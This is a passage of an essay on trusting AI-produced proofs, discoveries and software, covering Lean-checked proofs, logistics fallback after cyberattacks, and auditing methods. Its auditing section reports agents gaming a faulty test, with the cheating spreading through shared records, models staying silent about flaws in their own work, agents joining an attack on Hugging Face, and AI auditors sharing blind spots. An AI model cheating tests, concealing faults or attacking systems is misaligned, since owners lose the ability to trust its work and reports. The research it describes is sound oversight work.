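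Reading the original code at five seconds a line would take about 3,000 eight-hour days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter rewrite soon afterwards, on 25 November. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines. The readable edition has about 300,000 and would take 52 days to read at the same pace. The compact edition proves exactly the same theorems and passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

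Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from several AI tools. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright. A specialist can therefore follow the outline but must still trust the Lean code for much of the argument.

So far, the proof looks unstudied rather than incomprehensible. Mathematicians also have an advantage over engineers whose agents keep rewriting a program, because the original proof will not change.

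The number of unread lines is a poor guide to how much people understand. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude took eleven days to complete a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project that Buzzard had been leading since 2024. The code is some 14 million lines long. Mathematicians have understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so they know why it is true even if nobody ever reads the code. But Claude took a somewhat different route from Buzzard's team, and Buzzard says there is still work to do.

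### Certainty without a method

Number theorists have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis removed the "if" from all of them at once, even though nobody could yet explain the proof. De Toffoli and Duede therefore undervalue it, at least in the title of their paper, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

Proving a theorem used to require understanding the ideas that make it true, and whoever proved it could then explain those ideas to others. Any other mathematician could in principle check the proof alone, without trusting anyone. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for good explanations as well as for new proofs.

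For some problems, the ideas developed in solving them mattered more than the answer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Tao (2026) pointed out in early September that weather forecasters and engineers hardly need to know, because they already simulate fluids well. Mathematicians had hoped that work on the problem would lead to further advances, and Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could answer the question but spoil it as a source of new mathematics.

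OpenAI released a solution later that month, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one in November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) found the strategy of the November proof broadly clear. The proof builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows that an exact one lies nearby, one of the approaches experts expected to work. People can probably learn from it, though Tao says it still needs a proper write-up. He thought the Riemann proof was the least digested of that day's results, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge about it.

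Mathematicians cannot extract a method from Lean code just by translating it. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) explains how its authors turned Lean proofs by an AI system, AxiomProver, into an ordinary paper. The code spelled out every trivial step and relied on whichever existing results were most convenient, so they had to reconstruct the ideas before they could write them down. An engineer who inherits a program without an explanation of the ideas behind it faces much the same task.

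A model can write a readable proof to accompany the Lean version, but the two may not match. In a small example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to write in Lean a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model produced a correct proof using the right factors, and Lean accepted it. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might think that the original argument was sound.

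Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest step in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is a weaker statement. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and the theorem holds either way. But a mathematician who uses the stronger estimate in a new problem will be relying on something that Lean never checked.

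Tao argues that papers written by people usually show where the author struggled, for instance in an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and that readers learn from this where to slow down. Polished AI text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, even when the explanation is accurate.

### The search that found a CRISPR-like enzyme system

*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the disproof took, what it asked the model to do or how far people steered the work. Anyone hoping to repeat the success would want these details, but the proof's validity does not depend on them.

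Findings about the physical world depend more on their pipelines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Nobody knew what the system did in early October, when CNN published *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

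Here the result itself is partly unexplained, but biologists can investigate it with ordinary methods. They can use the DNA sequence to make the enzymes and test them without knowing how the agents found the sequence.

Reconstructing the search would be much harder. If every agent ran for the full 21 hours, they did nearly 20,000 hours of work, about ten years' worth for one person. An outsider would need the exact versions of the databases and the model, the agents' starting instructions and all the code they wrote. The outsider would also need to know which candidates the agents rejected, and why. A search through enough DNA will turn up some odd-looking sequences by chance, so one promising candidate out of ten means more than one out of ten thousand. Rerunning the search would not make up for missing records, because agents rarely take the same path twice.

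Records became important when other researchers recognised the finding. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to the New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic says that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

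Different records would test these explanations. A complete log of what people told the agents, before and during the search, would show whether anyone had pointed them towards a particular group of genes. To find out whether the Copenhagen work had reached the model in some other way, an investigator would need records of the training data and of who had access to users' conversations. If the records showed neither, the most likely explanation would be that two groups had found the same thing independently, which happens often in science. Without the records, outsiders have to weigh Anthropic's word against Mestre's suspicion.

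The answer also matters to a laboratory planning a similar search. If experts steered the agents at crucial moments, the laboratory will need experts as well as 21 hours of computing time.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

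These are scientists' own estimates, and two of the three organisations behind the study develop AI. A longer backlog can be useful, since a scientist with twenty plausible ideas can choose the best three to test. But it also resembles the code review queues at firms that adopted coding agents, and it creates the same temptation to check less carefully.

Mathematicians also have a backlog of AI-generated proofs to check. Tao describes an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős that contains dozens of these proofs. No expert has volunteered to check and vouch for many of them, and some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers by an unreleased model. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of that release, repeats OpenAI's warning that not all the results have Lean proofs and that some of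 those without "could have issues".

When a Lean proof exists, a person can check it without being an expert. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs that OpenAI had provided and confirmed that they were internally consistent, while admitting to not understanding any of them. Lean therefore makes proofs easier to check, but someone still has to understand and explain them.

AI can also speed up the checking of written arguments. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a rival proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. One expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the draft going online, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

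Enzymes have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A model can suggest what the new system does, but someone still has to make the enzymes, put them in cells and wait for the results.

### Using, correcting and extending a finding

Ted Chiang imagined scientists in this position in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a very short story written as a journal editorial and published in *Nature* in 2000. Enhanced people called metahumans have left ordinary researchers so far behind that nobody has sent the journal any original work for 25 years. Human scientists now interpret translations of metahuman papers and take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work. The editorial defends these efforts against people who call them a waste of time, arguing that human researchers may find applications that metahumans have overlooked.

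Chiang's sceptics have a point, since people can use a result without understanding how it was reached. Huiberts drew a conclusion from a proof without reading it, and if the new enzymes turn out to edit genes well, doctors won't need the agents' logs to use them.

Correcting a finding is harder without records of the pipeline that produced it. Suppose a database's curators discover that they mislabelled thousands of bacterial samples. A biologist with full records could see which agents had used those samples and repeat only the affected steps. Without the records, the biologist could still re-examine the enzyme system, but could not tell, without repeating the search, whether the agents had rejected better candidates because of the wrong labels.

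A biologist who wants to extend the search to newly sequenced microbes also has to know what the agents counted as a promising sign. If their criteria are lost, the new search may use different ones, and nobody will be able to compare its results properly with the earlier ones.

A theorem that Lean has accepted is unlikely to need correcting, but mathematicians will want to extend it to related problems. Tao argues that many applications become feasible only once people have fully digested a theory, which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

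Claude has already helped with part of that work. The compact Riemann proof, which is more than 200 times shorter than the original, appeared five days after it, while mathematicians were still trying to explain the main ideas. A mathematician with access to such a model can ask it to adapt the proof to a new problem, while one without access would have to start from the Lean code and Rubinstein's guide, which has thirteen unproved hypotheses.

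## Logistics systems and the return to manual operation

Logistics software decides where to store goods, which robot or worker fetches them, how much to order from suppliers and which route each van takes. Firms are handing parts of this work to AI. A warehouse has to ship each day's orders that day, which leaves little time to review the software's plans. The software also revises them whenever an order arrives or a road closes, so many are out of date before anyone could review them.

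### How Amazon predicts robot traffic

In many of Amazon's warehouses, goods sit on movable shelves called pods. A robot docks under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a worker takes out the item a customer ordered. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and that its robots worked at more than 300 sites. It also said that an AI model called DeepFleet would coordinate the robots' movements and improve their travel time by 10%.

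*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes models that predict robot traffic. A central coordinator gives each robot its tasks, and at every step a robot can drive forward, turn, load or unload, or wait. When hundreds of robots share a floor, they form jams and deadlocks that nobody planned. The researchers trained the models on records of where each robot was, where it was going and whether it was carrying anything.

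The researchers compared four designs. The best overall predicts a robot's next action from its 30 nearest neighbours and the floor around it. They tested it on a week of traffic from seven floors that they had kept out of its training. When it predicted 60 seconds ahead, its paths were off by an average of 8.7 metres, after allowing for differences in timing.

They also measured congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose by getting in one another's way. If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, the delay is 20%. The model's estimate was off by 3.4% of the true value, so in this example it would have predicted about 19.3% or 20.7%.

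An engineer who wants to know why the model predicts a jam in one corner will find 97 million numerical parameters and no readable rule. The engineer can still check the prediction by waiting a minute to see whether the jam forms.

The paper tested only these forecasts, but it lists rerouting robots and rescheduling their work as intended uses. Durham (2025), in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, said that "we still have a lot to figure out". AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes DeepFleet as a traffic management system that coordinates thousands of robots. The 10% improvement is Amazon's own figure.

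### A storeroom arranged by predicted demand

Software that assigns storage locations to goods can make a warehouse harder for people to use. Suppose a storeroom has six shelves, between 10 and 60 metres from the packing table, and the software forecasts 100 orders for tomorrow.

| Product | Expected orders | Distance if stored by category | Distance if stored by demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue pens | 10 | 10 m | 30 m |
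| Red pens | 5 | 20 m | 50 m |
| Copier paper | 40 | 30 m | 10 m |
| Card | 5 | 40 m | 60 m |
| Toilet paper | 30 | 50 m | 20 m |
| Bleach | 10 | 60 m | 40 m |

A worker who fetches one order at a time will walk 7.4 kilometres if the shelves are arranged by category, and 4.5 kilometres if the most popular products are nearest. The second arrangement cuts walking by 39%, and with six shelves, anyone can memorise it.

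Nobody can memorise the contents of 10,000 shelves that software rearranges as its forecasts change. Red pens might be beside bleach one week and dog food the next. If the software fails, a worker looking for red pens will have to check about 5,000 shelves on average, which takes nearly seven hours at five seconds each. In a warehouse arranged by category, the worker could follow signs to perhaps 50 shelves of stationery and find the pens in about two minutes.

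A recent printout of every product's location would solve most of this problem. People could easily read each entry, but they could not work out the list by looking at the shelves. It would go out of date as stock moved, and it would help less in a warehouse where people relied on robots to bring them the shelves.

### Little stock, little time and many firms

People can leave a logistics plan unread for years because the parcels keep arriving. When the software stops, they may have only hours to replace it, because a shop with empty shelves loses customers the same day. The Voyager team, by comparison, could spend five months on its repair.

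Good forecasts make this worse by letting firms keep less stock. Suppose a shop sells 20 boxes of copier paper a day and used to keep 200 in the back room. Reliable forecasts and daily deliveries let it manage with 40. The shop saves space and money, but if ordering fails it will run out in two days instead of ten.

The information needed to run the system is also spread across several firms. The shop knows what it has sold, the supplier knows what it has packed, and the haulier knows which lorry is carrying it. If the supplier restores last night's backup, its records won't show which lorries left this morning.

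Askul, a Japanese office supplies company, built its business on next-day delivery. In its annual report for the year to May 2026, Askul says it runs its whole supply chain on IT systems and works with its partners to eliminate duplicated work and wasted time. But duplicated work and spare time also help people cope when something fails. After ransomware disabled Askul's systems in October 2025, The Record reported that the retailers Muji, Loft and Sogo & Seibu had to halt online orders because they relied on Askul's logistics.

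### Ten days without computers at Maersk

The shipping company Maersk lost its computer systems in June 2017 to NotPetya, malware that encrypted computers around the world. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, described the recovery at the World Economic Forum the following January. According to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*, the company worked manually for ten days with "no IT" while its technical staff reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. Snabe said the reinstallation would normally take six months.

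Ti Insight quotes Snabe as saying that volume fell by only 20% and that staff handled the remaining 80% manually. The workload was heavy because a ship carrying 10,000 to 20,000 containers reached a port every 15 minutes. SecurityWeek puts the cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million.

Snabe gave the 80% as a round number in a speech and did not explain how Maersk had measured it. He credited "human resilience" rather than any particular procedure or set of paper records. The nature of sea freight probably helped too. A ship already at sea can carry on to its next port, and a delay of a few days matters less on a voyage that takes weeks than on a next-day delivery.

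### Closing the breakers by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) reports that they opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped workstations and flooded the companies' call centres with fake calls so that customers could not report the outage.

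Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, says the outages lasted one to six hours and the companies took months to fully restore their IT systems. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* also says the operators remained constrained for a substantial period after the power came back. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the cost.

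The companies restored supply within hours, much faster than Maersk recovered, because the breakers had manual controls and the staff knew where to find them and how to use them. The job was also simpler than running a warehouse. Once somebody closes a breaker, electricity flows to the homes behind it, and nobody has to decide which home receives which unit of power.

### Askul's first month at 5% of normal sales

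Askul had a much harder time. Trend Micro, a security company that analysed Askul's account of the attack, says the intruders first got in on 5 June 2025 through a contractor's administrator account. On 19 October they encrypted the logistics systems that ran Askul's warehouses. Some of Askul's backups were in the same data centre, and the attackers encrypted those too.

Askul stopped taking orders on its websites and set up a way to ship goods by hand without its logistics systems. It accepted faxed orders for a limited range of products. Jiji Press' *Askul to Resume Online Sales in Dec. at Earliest* (2025) reports that the first trial shipments covered 37 items, including copier paper and toilet paper, and that Askul planned to expand the range to 237 in mid-November.

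The company's accounting months end on the 20th, so the first one after the attack began two days later. Askul's *2026年5月期4月度月次業績のお知らせ* (2026), a monthly sales report, shows that sales were 4.9% of their year-earlier level in that month, 25% in the second and 62% in the third. In the first month, the main business had about 90% fewer customers than a year earlier, and those who did buy spent roughly half as much.

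Adnkronos' *Askul Resumes System-Based Shipments after Cyberattack* (2025) reports that two centres began using the warehouse software again in mid-December, with eight more to follow. The first two months of the outage therefore best show what Askul could do mostly by hand. By February 2026 the company had restored its main services to their earlier standard, but April sales were still 7% lower than a year earlier.

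Askul recorded ¥5.1 billion in recovery and related costs, plus ¥1.3 billion in depreciation on idle equipment and software. Lost business cost much more. Annual sales fell by about ¥81 billion, or 16.8%, and an operating profit of ¥14 billion turned into a loss of ¥17.4 billion. The opening of a new distribution centre and a large sales promotion after the recovery accounted for part of that loss.

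These sales figures understate how many parcels people could have sent by hand, because Askul had closed its websites and some customers had presumably gone elsewhere. Even so, Askul's 5% is far below Maersk's 80%. Askul packs small orders from a wide range of products, and it explains in *Logistics and Digital Transformation* that it uses AI and extensive automation because workers are scarce. A firm that automates for that reason is unlikely to have enough people when the automation stops.

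The brewer Asahi did better after a ransomware attack in September 2025. Claims Journal's *Japanese Companies Brace for More Attacks as Cybercrimes Climb* (2025) reports that the company took its distribution system offline and went back to taking orders by phone. According to Just Food, Asahi's factories restarted within a week, and October beer sales were over 90% of the previous year's. Sales dropped below 80% in November, partly because customers had rushed to order when shipments resumed.

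Asahi's other products suffered more. Claims Journal's *Asahi Sales Drop Worsens as Cyber Hack Disruption Lingers* (2025) reports that soft drink sales fell by about 40% in October and 25% in November. Still, a brewer can fill a lorry with a few products for a few large buyers, and people can organise those deliveries by phone far more easily than deliveries of thousands of mixed boxes.

### A simpler plan that people can carry out

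None of these organisations tried to work out by hand the plan its software would have made. Askul cut its range to 37 products, and the Ukrainian companies sent people to close breakers. Manual fallback therefore requires enough people and a simpler plan that they can carry out with the same buildings and equipment, but nobody has to understand the original plan.

An AI-designed system can make a return to manual operation harder even when the system is easy to understand. In the red pens example, the software has physically arranged the warehouse for its own use. Even the people who best understand the forecasting model would struggle to find the pens there, whereas staff who know nothing about forecasting could run a warehouse with labelled aisles.

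Sometimes no simpler plan is acceptable. On 13 November 2026, a network failure disrupted communications at 17 US air traffic control centres, and the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide, which it describes in *Nationwide Ground Stop* as a precaution. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reports that the halt lasted about five hours and that, according to its sources, a network update had caused the failure. Aircraft on the ground can wait safely, though at great expense, but an electricity company has no equally safe way to pause.

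Maersk and the other organisations lost mostly conventional software for a short time, and losing an AI-built system would probably be worse. Maersk could reinstall its applications because it still had copies, and its technical staff knew what they were for. Other workers in these organisations still knew how to take a phone order or operate a breaker. None of the cases shows how long people could have continued if nobody could restore the software, let alone if the AI that maintained it were permanently unavailable.

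Askul's sales rose fivefold between the first and second months, when most shipping was still manual, so people can evidently improve a makeshift process quickly. But the company also reports that manual work made its logistics less efficient, and that prioritizing products customers urgently needed, such as copier paper, reduced its profit margin. A firm that could afford this for two months might not be able to afford it for two years.

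The attacks were also obvious, so staff knew at once that they had to work differently, whether or not they had rehearsed it. A planning system that kept running but gradually ordered too little medicine might show no obvious sign of failure until pharmacies ran short. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory also risked finding out too late.

Asia News Network's *Ransomware attacks hitting Japan's small, midsize firms* describes an attack that halted work at the headquarters of a smaller Japanese company but spared its core system, which was about 40 years old and had a specially designed operating system. By about 3 p.m., staff were using that system to check stock while they took orders by phone and fax, and the factories kept running on rough estimates of demand. The company was lucky to still have the system, which it had planned to retire about six months later.

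## Auditing a system without understanding it

It is much harder to tell whether running software does what it should than to tell that it has stopped, especially if nobody understands how it works. The owner can test it, get a mathematical proof of how it behaves, or ask another AI to examine it, but all these methods depend on somebody knowing what the system is for.

### What testing can establish

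Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and its owner wants to claim that it fails less than *p* times an hour. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of running for *t* hours without a failure would be e^(−*pt*). For 95% confidence in the claim, that chance must be no more than 5%. Solving e^(−*pt*) = 0.05 gives *pt* ≈ 3, so the test has to last about 3/*p* hours.

Testing can support modest claims about reliability in a practical amount of time. To show that a program fails less than once in 1,000 hours, a tester needs 3,000 hours without a failure, which takes four months on one computer or 30 hours on a hundred. By the same rule, three million correct charges in a row support the claim that a billing program gets fewer than one charge in a million wrong. At a tenth of a second per charge, that test takes three and a half days. But somebody also has to establish the right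 answer in every case, and Butler and Finelli warn in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this often takes longer than running the program.

Testing cannot practically demonstrate very high reliability. A common requirement for critical systems on passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met this requirement, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

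Fixing faults found during the test has limited benefit, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first and the rest are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. If agents change a program every week, each version runs for at most 168 hours on one computer, and a week without failures supports only the claim that the program fails less than once in 56 hours.

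The formula also holds only if the tests resemble ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on who is using it, because one user may run into a fault constantly and another may never meet it. This matters most when someone has planted the fault. Suppose the billing program gives a free subscription to anyone who enters a particular code of 20 letters. The number of possible codes has 29 digits, so three million random tests will almost certainly miss the right one. The measured failure rate would be close to zero, but it would not reflect the risk, because the person who planted the code can use it on the first day.

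### Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification can cover every possible input, including the free-subscription code. Suppose the billing program has a small function that decides refunds. It takes the amount a customer paid and the amount the customer wants back, neither of which can be negative, and returns whichever is smaller. Verifying it takes three steps:

1. Somebody writes a specification, for example that the refund is never negative and never more than the customer paid.
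2. A person or an AI writes a proof. If the request is larger than the payment, the function returns the payment, which is not negative and cannot exceed itself. Otherwise it returns the request, which is not negative and, in this case, is no larger than the payment. There are no other cases.
3. A proof checker, such as Lean, goes through every step and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

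The checker only has to recognise a valid proof, not find one. It can therefore be small enough for people to read, or for a second team to rewrite from scratch, even when the proof is enormous. Lean has a small core like this, which is why mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof without reading it. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, relies instead on a large automatic solver called Z3, so its users have to trust more software.

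AI has made proofs about software easier to produce. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of using language models to turn a description of an algorithm into a verified program. It also cites ATLAS, which generates complete verified programs in large numbers. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) refers to similar work on programming-contest problems, modules that store and organise data, and code spread across a repository. Most of this work concerns algorithms and components, which are much smaller than a tax system or the new version of Bun, and Wesselink and colleagues had to plan around the difficulty of verifying large programs reliably. But after the Riemann proof, the length of proofs seems unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

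The specification is harder to get right. A refund function that always returned zero would meet the one above, because zero is never negative and never more than the customer paid. The owner can rule this out by requiring that customers get the full amount they ask for whenever it is no more than they paid. But a customer who paid £30 could then ask for £30 back, receive it, and ask again. Each refund meets the specification and the proof is valid, but the firm loses £30. No checker can detect this, because the specification has no rule about earlier refunds. Somebody who knows the business has to read the specification and find what is missing.

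An AI can also draft specifications, and several recent studies examine how well models do this, including *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) and *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026). A proof checker alone cannot determine whether a specification is faithful to its requirements, because the requirements start out as prose or as somebody's intentions. If the same model misreads the requirements the same way when writing both the specification and the program, the two will agree and the proof will succeed.

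Reading a specification should take less time than reading the program. At the ratio of words to code in Deng and colleagues' test, a million-line program would need a specification of about 2.4 million words. A person could read that in 20 eight-hour days, while reading the code at five seconds a line would take 174. But the specifications in the test were written in ordinary language, and formal ones take longer to read.

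A valid proof can also stop applying when the world changes. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a proof covers a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not the product in use. A proof about the billing program relies on assumptions about how Stripe's service responds. If Stripe retires a parameter, the proof is still valid, but it describes the old service. Dafny also lets programmers mark statements that the verifier should accept without proof, such as statements about outside software. An auditor has to read those as carefully as the specification.

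### Whether the source code is what runs

Most proofs about software concern its source code, but a computer runs an executable, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that the executable may not match the source code.

Thompson began with a harmless example. The C compiler was itself written in C, and he wanted it to accept the symbol \v for the vertical tab (character code 11). The existing compiler could not translate \v, so he first put the number 11 in the compiler's source code and compiled it. The new compiler could translate \v, so he then replaced the 11 in the source with \v itself. After that, the number no longer appeared in this part of the source, but each new compiler inherited it from the one before.

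A malicious programmer can hide instructions in the same way. Thompson added code to a compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password he knew. A second addition recognised the compiler's own source code and put both additions back when it was compiled. Thompson could then delete the additions from the source, and every later version built with this compiler would still contain them. Anyone who read the source code of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code.

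David A. Wheeler offered a reply in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was made by compiling its own source code with an earlier copy of itself. The auditor compiles that source code with a second, unrelated compiler. Different compilers translate in different ways, so the result will have different machine instructions from the suspect compiler. But if the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, both will do what the source code describes.

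The auditor then uses the result to compile the same source code again. Two programs that do the same job should produce the same output, so this second result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. If the suspect contains hidden instructions like Thompson's, the unrelated compiler will not have copied them, and the second result will not match. The test works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, which most do or can be made to do.

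Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one. An attacker could defeat it by corrupting the second compiler too, but the auditor can choose that compiler after the attack or write a new one. Carlini's experiment suggests that writing a new compiler is becoming cheap. An accidental bug in the second compiler is more likely to prevent a match and cause a false alarm than to hide an attack.

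*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust* explains that passing the test means only that people can read the source code instead of the executable. Malicious instructions in the source will still pass. If agents wrote a million lines that nobody has read, the owner learns only that the computer runs those lines. This is still useful because any proof or review of the source then applies to the running program.

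Wheeler thinks the method could extend to chips, but establishing that two pieces of hardware are identical is much harder. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2. A single employee at a chip factory could sabotage a chip this way. A newer X-ray technique may let engineers compare a finished chip with its design without destroying the chip. But chip designers often buy parts whose contents the supplier won't let them see, so they may not know what to look for.

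### AI auditors and shared mistakes

A proof needs a specification, and most programs don't have one. An AI auditor doesn't need one to read the code and look for anything suspicious. It can read far more than people can and work much faster. For example, AI models helped people find problems in Masullo's long draft proof within hours. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Anthropic has built auditing agents that design tests for new models and run open-ended investigations of them, though with many limitations.

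Sometimes a system's records are too long for people to read, and they have no realistic alternative to using AI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated an incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending a minute on each would need about 146 eight-hour days to read them, and the agents' full transcripts were even longer. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records.

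When an AI investigates a system, people can check some of its findings. If it reports that a certain agent sent a certain message, a person can look at the record. A report that no other agent sent anything similar is much harder to confirm, because someone would have to read all the other agents' messages.

An auditor may also miss the same faults as the builder. According to Transformer, users of Claude Opus 4.5 noticed glaring problems that the model had not mentioned but identified at once when asked about them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that this happens because training can penalise a model for pointing out problems in its own work. A separate auditor rewarded for finding faults should therefore report them better than the builder does. But it may still share the builder's misunderstandings, particularly if both run on the same model. A newer model may share them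 too, because companies use existing models to help train their successors and may pass on their blind spots.

Engineers met a similar problem when they tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli show how much voting would help if the versions' errors were independent. If three versions each gave a wrong answer once in a million runs, at least two would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

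Auditors that work separately can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose every auditor finds the easy 80% of a program's faults but has only an even chance of finding each of the remaining 20%. One auditor will miss 10% of all the faults. Two auditors will both miss 5%, because the second will miss half of the hard faults that the first missed. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only 1%. A third auditor would still help, cutting the figure to 2.5%, but with independent errors it would be 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason why separately written programs fail together.

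### Cheating that spreads after an auditor rejects it

An auditor can catch nearly every bad piece of work and still fail to protect a project. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade the kind of code that would pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

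When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, a separate AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut the share that cheated from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents were more effective if they came early. When a team had one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning.

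The results suggest that owners should hide rejected work from the builders as well as keep it out of the finished program. Starting a new agent may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but a new agent given only the earlier agent's notes was barely more likely to cheat than usual. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

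Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the percentages don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The experiments also tested builders rather than auditors. Auditors may be susceptible too, though, and an owner can easily have each one reach its verdict before seeing the others'.

### Settling a disagreement between auditors

Suppose one AI auditor reports that the billing program can charge a customer twice, and another reports that it cannot. The owner can ask the first auditor for the exact sequence of events that leads to a double charge, then run that sequence on a copy of the program. If the copy charges the customer twice, the first auditor is right. This is a better way to decide than taking a vote among more auditors, since they may all make the same mistake.

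If nothing happens, the second auditor hasn't yet won, because a different sequence might work. The second auditor can try to prove that no invoice ever leads to more than one charge, and a proof checker can then settle the dispute. In both cases, the owner relies on a simple test that people can follow and doesn't have to judge which auditor argues better.

Some disagreements are about what the program should do. A customer who clicks "buy" twice might have made a mistake or might want two gift subscriptions. A person has to decide which interpretation the firm should adopt, because neither a test run nor a proof can settle that.

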